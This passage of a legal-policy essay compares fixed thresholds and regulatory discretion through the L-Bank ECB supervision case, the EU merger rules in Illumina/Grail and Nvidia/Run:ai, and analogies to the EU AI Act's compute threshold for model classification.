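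L-Bank argued that it was low-risk, because it could hardly become insolvent, and that the German authorities could protect financial stability well enough without the ECB. The ECB answered that a bank's riskiness wasn't relevant to its classification. It also said it didn't have to show any fault in German supervision before taking over. L-Bank lost before the ECB's internal review board and sued in March 2015.

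The General Court dismissed the case. Its press release, *The General Court dismisses the action brought by the Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg* (2017), explains that a bank above the threshold can avoid direct ECB supervision only if national authorities would be "better able" to achieve the law's aims, including consistently high standards. L-Bank had argued only that German supervision was sufficient.

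On appeal, L-Bank argued that a bank should qualify if national supervision would be at least as effective as the ECB's. It also complained that the General Court had asked for something impossible to prove. The Court of Justice rejected both arguments in May 2019. It held that equally good supervision wasn't enough, and that nothing had stopped L-Bank from offering evidence that German supervision would be better. L-Bank had eventually claimed that it would be, citing the variety of laws and authorities that governed its work, but the Court found the bare claim "manifestly insufficient".

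It is hard to think of a bank that would pass this test. A strict reading still makes sense, because judging a bank's risk is the supervisor's main job. If the ECB had to assess every bank's risk to determine who supervises it, much of the supervision would be done before jurisdiction was settled, and the €30 billion threshold would save no work.

The EU's AI Act can be more generous to a provider that contests its model's classification, because the Commission supervises the provider whether it wins or loses. If the 10^25 threshold also determined who supervised the provider, two authorities might assess the same risk and disagree about which of them was in charge.

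### Whose power national supervisors use

L-Bank also argued in its appeal that the EU had given the ECB exclusive competence over significant banks only, and that national authorities had kept their own competence over the rest. On this view, an exception for L-Bank would have left it under the authority that had always supervised it.

The Court of Justice, however, read the regulation as making the ECB "exclusively competent" for a list of supervisory tasks in relation to "all" banks in the participating countries, without distinguishing between large and small ones. National authorities assist the ECB by carrying out some of those tasks for less significant banks. The General Court had called this a decentralised implementation of the ECB's exclusive competence. So a German official who inspects a small savings bank under these rules is exercising a power that belongs to the ECB.

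The €30 billion threshold therefore divides the work of supervision more than the authority over it. The ECB can, after consulting the national authority, take over direct supervision of any less significant bank at any time if necessary for consistently high standards. By contrast, an American state that licenses small quantities of plutonium acts under its own law.

If a federal AI agency copied the ECB's arrangement, a state such as California would have staff and responsibilities but not the right to set its own policy, which is most of what the states want to protect.

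Germany's Federal Constitutional Court was uneasy about the European arrangement too. In July 2019 it upheld the ECB's role on the understanding that the EU had not completely transferred supervision of all banks to the ECB. Whether the transfer was complete hasn't mattered much in practice, but it would if the ECB began directly supervising large numbers of small German banks.

L-Bank soon left ECB supervision through a change in legislation. Andersen's *L-Bank Subject to ECB Supervision*, a law firm's note on the judgment, had predicted this from a coming change in EU banking law. The amending directive, which the EU adopted later in May 2019, exempted L-Bank and several other German development banks by name. Legislators could exclude a whole type of bank from the system, while the courts could only decide whether one bank met the existing exception.

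### When a merger goes to Brussels

Under the EU's Merger Regulation of 2004, the turnover of the merging companies determines which competition authority, if any, must approve the deal. The European Commission reviews a merger under the main test if the companies together have worldwide turnover above €5 billion and at least two of them each have turnover above €250 million in the EU. A second test lowers the worldwide threshold to €2.5 billion but also requires substantial sales in at least three member states.

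Both tests have an exception for mergers that mainly concern one country. If each company makes more than two thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state, the Commission doesn't review the merger, but that state's authority can review it under national law.

| | Alder | Beech |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide turnover | €4 billion | €2 billion |
| EU turnover | €3 billion | €1 billion |
| Turnover in Germany | €2.4 billion | €700 million |
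| German share of EU turnover | 80% | 70% |

Together the chains have worldwide turnover of €6 billion, and each has EU turnover well above €250 million. But each makes more than two thirds of its EU sales in Germany, so the German authority reviews the merger. If Beech's German sales were €650 million, its share would be 65% and the Commission would review the merger. The Commission would also review it if Beech made 70% of its EU sales in France, because the two chains would have different main markets.

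In 2005, this rule determined who would review a hostile bid by the Spanish company Gas Natural for Endesa, an electricity company. Endesa argued that the Commission should review it because, under new international accounting standards, less than two thirds of Endesa's EU turnover came from Spain. Its audited accounts for 2004, which followed the older Spanish standards, showed a higher share. The Commission relied on the audited accounts and left the bid to Spain, and an EU court upheld that decision in 2006. Endesa had published those accounts before the bid, so neither company could have shaped them to get the regulator it preferred.

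### Referral in both directions

The companies' turnover initially determines which authority reviews a merger, but the authorities can change this by referring the case. The Commission can refer all or part of a merger to a member state whose markets would be particularly affected, either at that state's request or because the companies ask before they notify the deal. For example, it might let Germany examine the effect of a supermarket merger on towns in Bavaria and review the rest itself.

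Cases can also go from the states to the Commission. If at least three member states could review a merger under their own laws, the companies can ask for a single review by the Commission instead, but any of those states can veto the request. Under Article 22 of the Merger Regulation, one or more states can ask the Commission to examine a merger that affects trade between member states and threatens competition in their territory.

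Article 22 was originally meant to help countries that had no merger law. Better Regulation's *Illumina Grail EU court overturns approach to killer acquisitions* explains that the EU added another purpose in 1997, to help with deals that would otherwise need separate reviews in several countries. By 2020 nearly every member state had its own merger law, and the Commission had found a new use for the article.

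### Illumina and Grail

Turnover is a poor measure of a young company's importance. A large firm may buy a start-up that has a promising product but no customers, perhaps to stop it from becoming a rival, and no turnover test will detect the problem. Competition lawyers call such a deal a killer acquisition when the buyer intends to shut the product down.

In September 2020 Illumina, an American genetic analysis company, announced that it would pay about $8 billion for Grail, which was developing blood tests to detect cancer early. Grail had no turnover anywhere, so the deal didn't meet the Commission's thresholds. It didn't meet any member state's thresholds either.

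After receiving a complaint, the Commission invited the member states to refer the deal to it under Article 22. France did so, and Belgium, Greece, Iceland, the Netherlands and Norway joined the request (Iceland and Norway take part through the European Economic Area). None of the six could have reviewed the deal under its own law. The Commission accepted the requests on 19 April 2021 (Autorité de la concurrence, 2024).

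Illumina challenged the decision, and the General Court backed the Commission in July 2022. According to Macfarlanes' *Illumina Grail CJEU clips Commission's wings*, the court rejected the argument about legal certainty because the Commission had acted openly and in line with its earlier practice and guidance. Illumina had meanwhile completed the purchase without waiting for approval. The Commission later prohibited the deal and fined Illumina €432 million for going ahead.

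The Court of Justice set aside the General Court's judgment on 3 September 2024 and annulled the decisions to accept the referrals. The main reason, according to its press release, *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024), was that companies must be able to determine easily whether an authority has to examine their deal, which authority, and under what procedure. The thresholds are an important guarantee of this, but the Commission had made them nearly useless as a guide by encouraging referrals from states that had no power to review the deal.

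The Commission had treated Article 22 as a "corrective mechanism" for any merger that threatened competition but fell below the thresholds. The Court found no such general purpose in the text or its history, and it noted that the Merger Regulation has its own procedure for changing the thresholds. Cleary Gottlieb's *Illumina Grail ECJ rules European Commission lacks jurisdiction to review merger* quotes the Court as describing this procedure as a way to make a "rapid adjustment" when the thresholds no longer identify potentially harmful deals. But the member states' governments would have to vote for a change, and the €5 billion threshold dates from 1989.

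The ruling came too late to save the merger because, as Pinsent Masons noted, Illumina had already sold Grail. Illumina announced that it no longer had to pay the fine, according to Foo's *Illumina wins Grail battle in blow to EU merger power*. For more than three years, neither the company nor the Commission had known for certain whether the review was lawful.

### Calling in small deals

The judgment blocked referrals only from states that lacked jurisdiction themselves, so a state could get around it by giving its own competition authority power to review more deals. The same day, in a statement reproduced in TipRanks' *EU says Court of Justice judgment annuls decision to probe Illumina deal*, the Commission promised to keep accepting referrals from states with jurisdiction. It noted that several of them could now demand notification of deals below their thresholds, which lawyers refer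 to as a call-in power.

Within weeks, Italy used its power to call in Nvidia's $700 million purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up with negligible revenue whose software helps companies make better use of their AI chips. According to EU Reporter, Italian law lets the competition authority call in a deal below its turnover thresholds if it finds concrete risks to competition and certain other conditions are met. Italy referred the purchase to the Commission, which accepted the referral on 31 October 2024 and later cleared the deal without conditions.

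Nvidia sued the Commission in January 2025 even though it had won approval. It argues that the Commission misinterpreted Article 22 and violated the *Illumina* judgment, according to EUR-Lex's summary. In a statement that Verdict quotes, Nvidia objected to "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers", which let an authority wait until companies have agreed a deal before deciding whether its rules apply. Nvidia also claims that Italy made its request too late, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Nvidia filed suit challenging EC's investigation of the Run:ai Labs acquisition*, which adds that the lawsuit can't undo the clearance.

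The Commission seems to have the better argument on the wording of *Illumina*. The Court objected to referrals from authorities that weren't competent under their own national law, and Italian law made Italy's authority competent. Nvidia's argument is closer to the Court's reasoning about certainty, because a company can't easily predict whether an official will see a concrete risk in its deal.

The General Court heard the case in March 2026. Boyce (2026) reports in *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in* that the judges asked why Nvidia hadn't challenged Italy's decision in the national courts. The question suggests that the court could dispose of the case on that ground, since Italian judges would naturally decide whether Italy used its own power correctly.

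In June, with the case still undecided, Irish competition official Geoffrey Gray warned that a defeat for the Commission would be a "huge headache". Gray counted nine EU countries with call-in powers and another 12 due to get them (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*). If none of them could refer a called-in deal to the Commission, as many as 21 authorities might review the same purchase at different times. Nvidia argues for certainty, but its victory could leave companies with less certainty unless the countries also lost their call-in powers.

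Brazil's competition authority, Cade, applied its own threshold more strictly. It unanimously closed its investigation of the same purchase because the companies didn't meet the turnover criteria for mandatory notification, according to TNOnline's *Cade arquiva investigação de aquisição da israelense Run:ai pela fabricante de chips*. The commissioner in charge of the case, Carlos Jacques, still thought turnover shouldn't necessarily be the only consideration when a technology giant buys a start-up.

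### A fixed line or discretion

Fixed thresholds produced opposite errors in the two European cases. One put L-Bank, which could hardly fail, under ECB supervision, and the other left out an $8 billion purchase that the Commission considered harmful enough to prohibit. The L-Bank error was less harmful, because the bank had to deal with a supervisor it didn't want, while a harmful merger that nobody reviews may leave customers with higher prices or fewer products for years.

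Lowering a merger threshold to catch a few important small cases also burdens many companies whose mergers are harmless. Suppose that companies in one country agree 1,000 mergers a year below the threshold, and that five of them threaten competition. A threshold low enough to include all five might require several hundred companies to file papers and wait for an answer. With a call-in power, the authority could examine only the five. But it would also create uncertainty, which is a less visible burden. Any of the 1,000 mergers might be called in, and some companies may pay for legal advice or abandon a harmless deal.

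Gray considers call-in powers "pro-business" because Ireland and other countries introduced them while raising their ordinary thresholds. Ireland reviewed about 100 mergers in 2025, and he expected the new thresholds, due on 1 July 2026, to cut that number by about half. He said nearly every country with a call-in power, apart from Italy, had used it only once. These figures support combining higher thresholds with a call-in power, though they don't show how many companies changed their plans for fear of a call-in.

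A legislature can reduce this uncertainty by limiting the authority's discretion. Italy's authority can call in a deal only if the companies exceed one of its two national turnover thresholds or have combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and only within six months of completion. Two small start-ups can therefore rule out a call-in by checking their accounts, while Nvidia has to allow for one in any deal it makes. The AI Act similarly lists criteria for designating models below 10^25 FLOP, which gives the Commission the express power it lacked in *Illumina*.

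Discretion is also easier to accept when it changes only the supervisor. If the ECB takes over a small bank, the bank has to follow much the same rules as before. The Grail purchase, by contrast, had needed no approval anywhere in Europe, but it faced a possible ban once the Commission took it up. A federal AI agency could likewise reasonably have wide discretion to take over a model from a state regulator if the rules were identical. If the agency could impose duties on a previously unregulated model, it should have to publish its criteria in advance and act within a deadline, because the developer may have trained and sold the model on the assumption that no duties applied.
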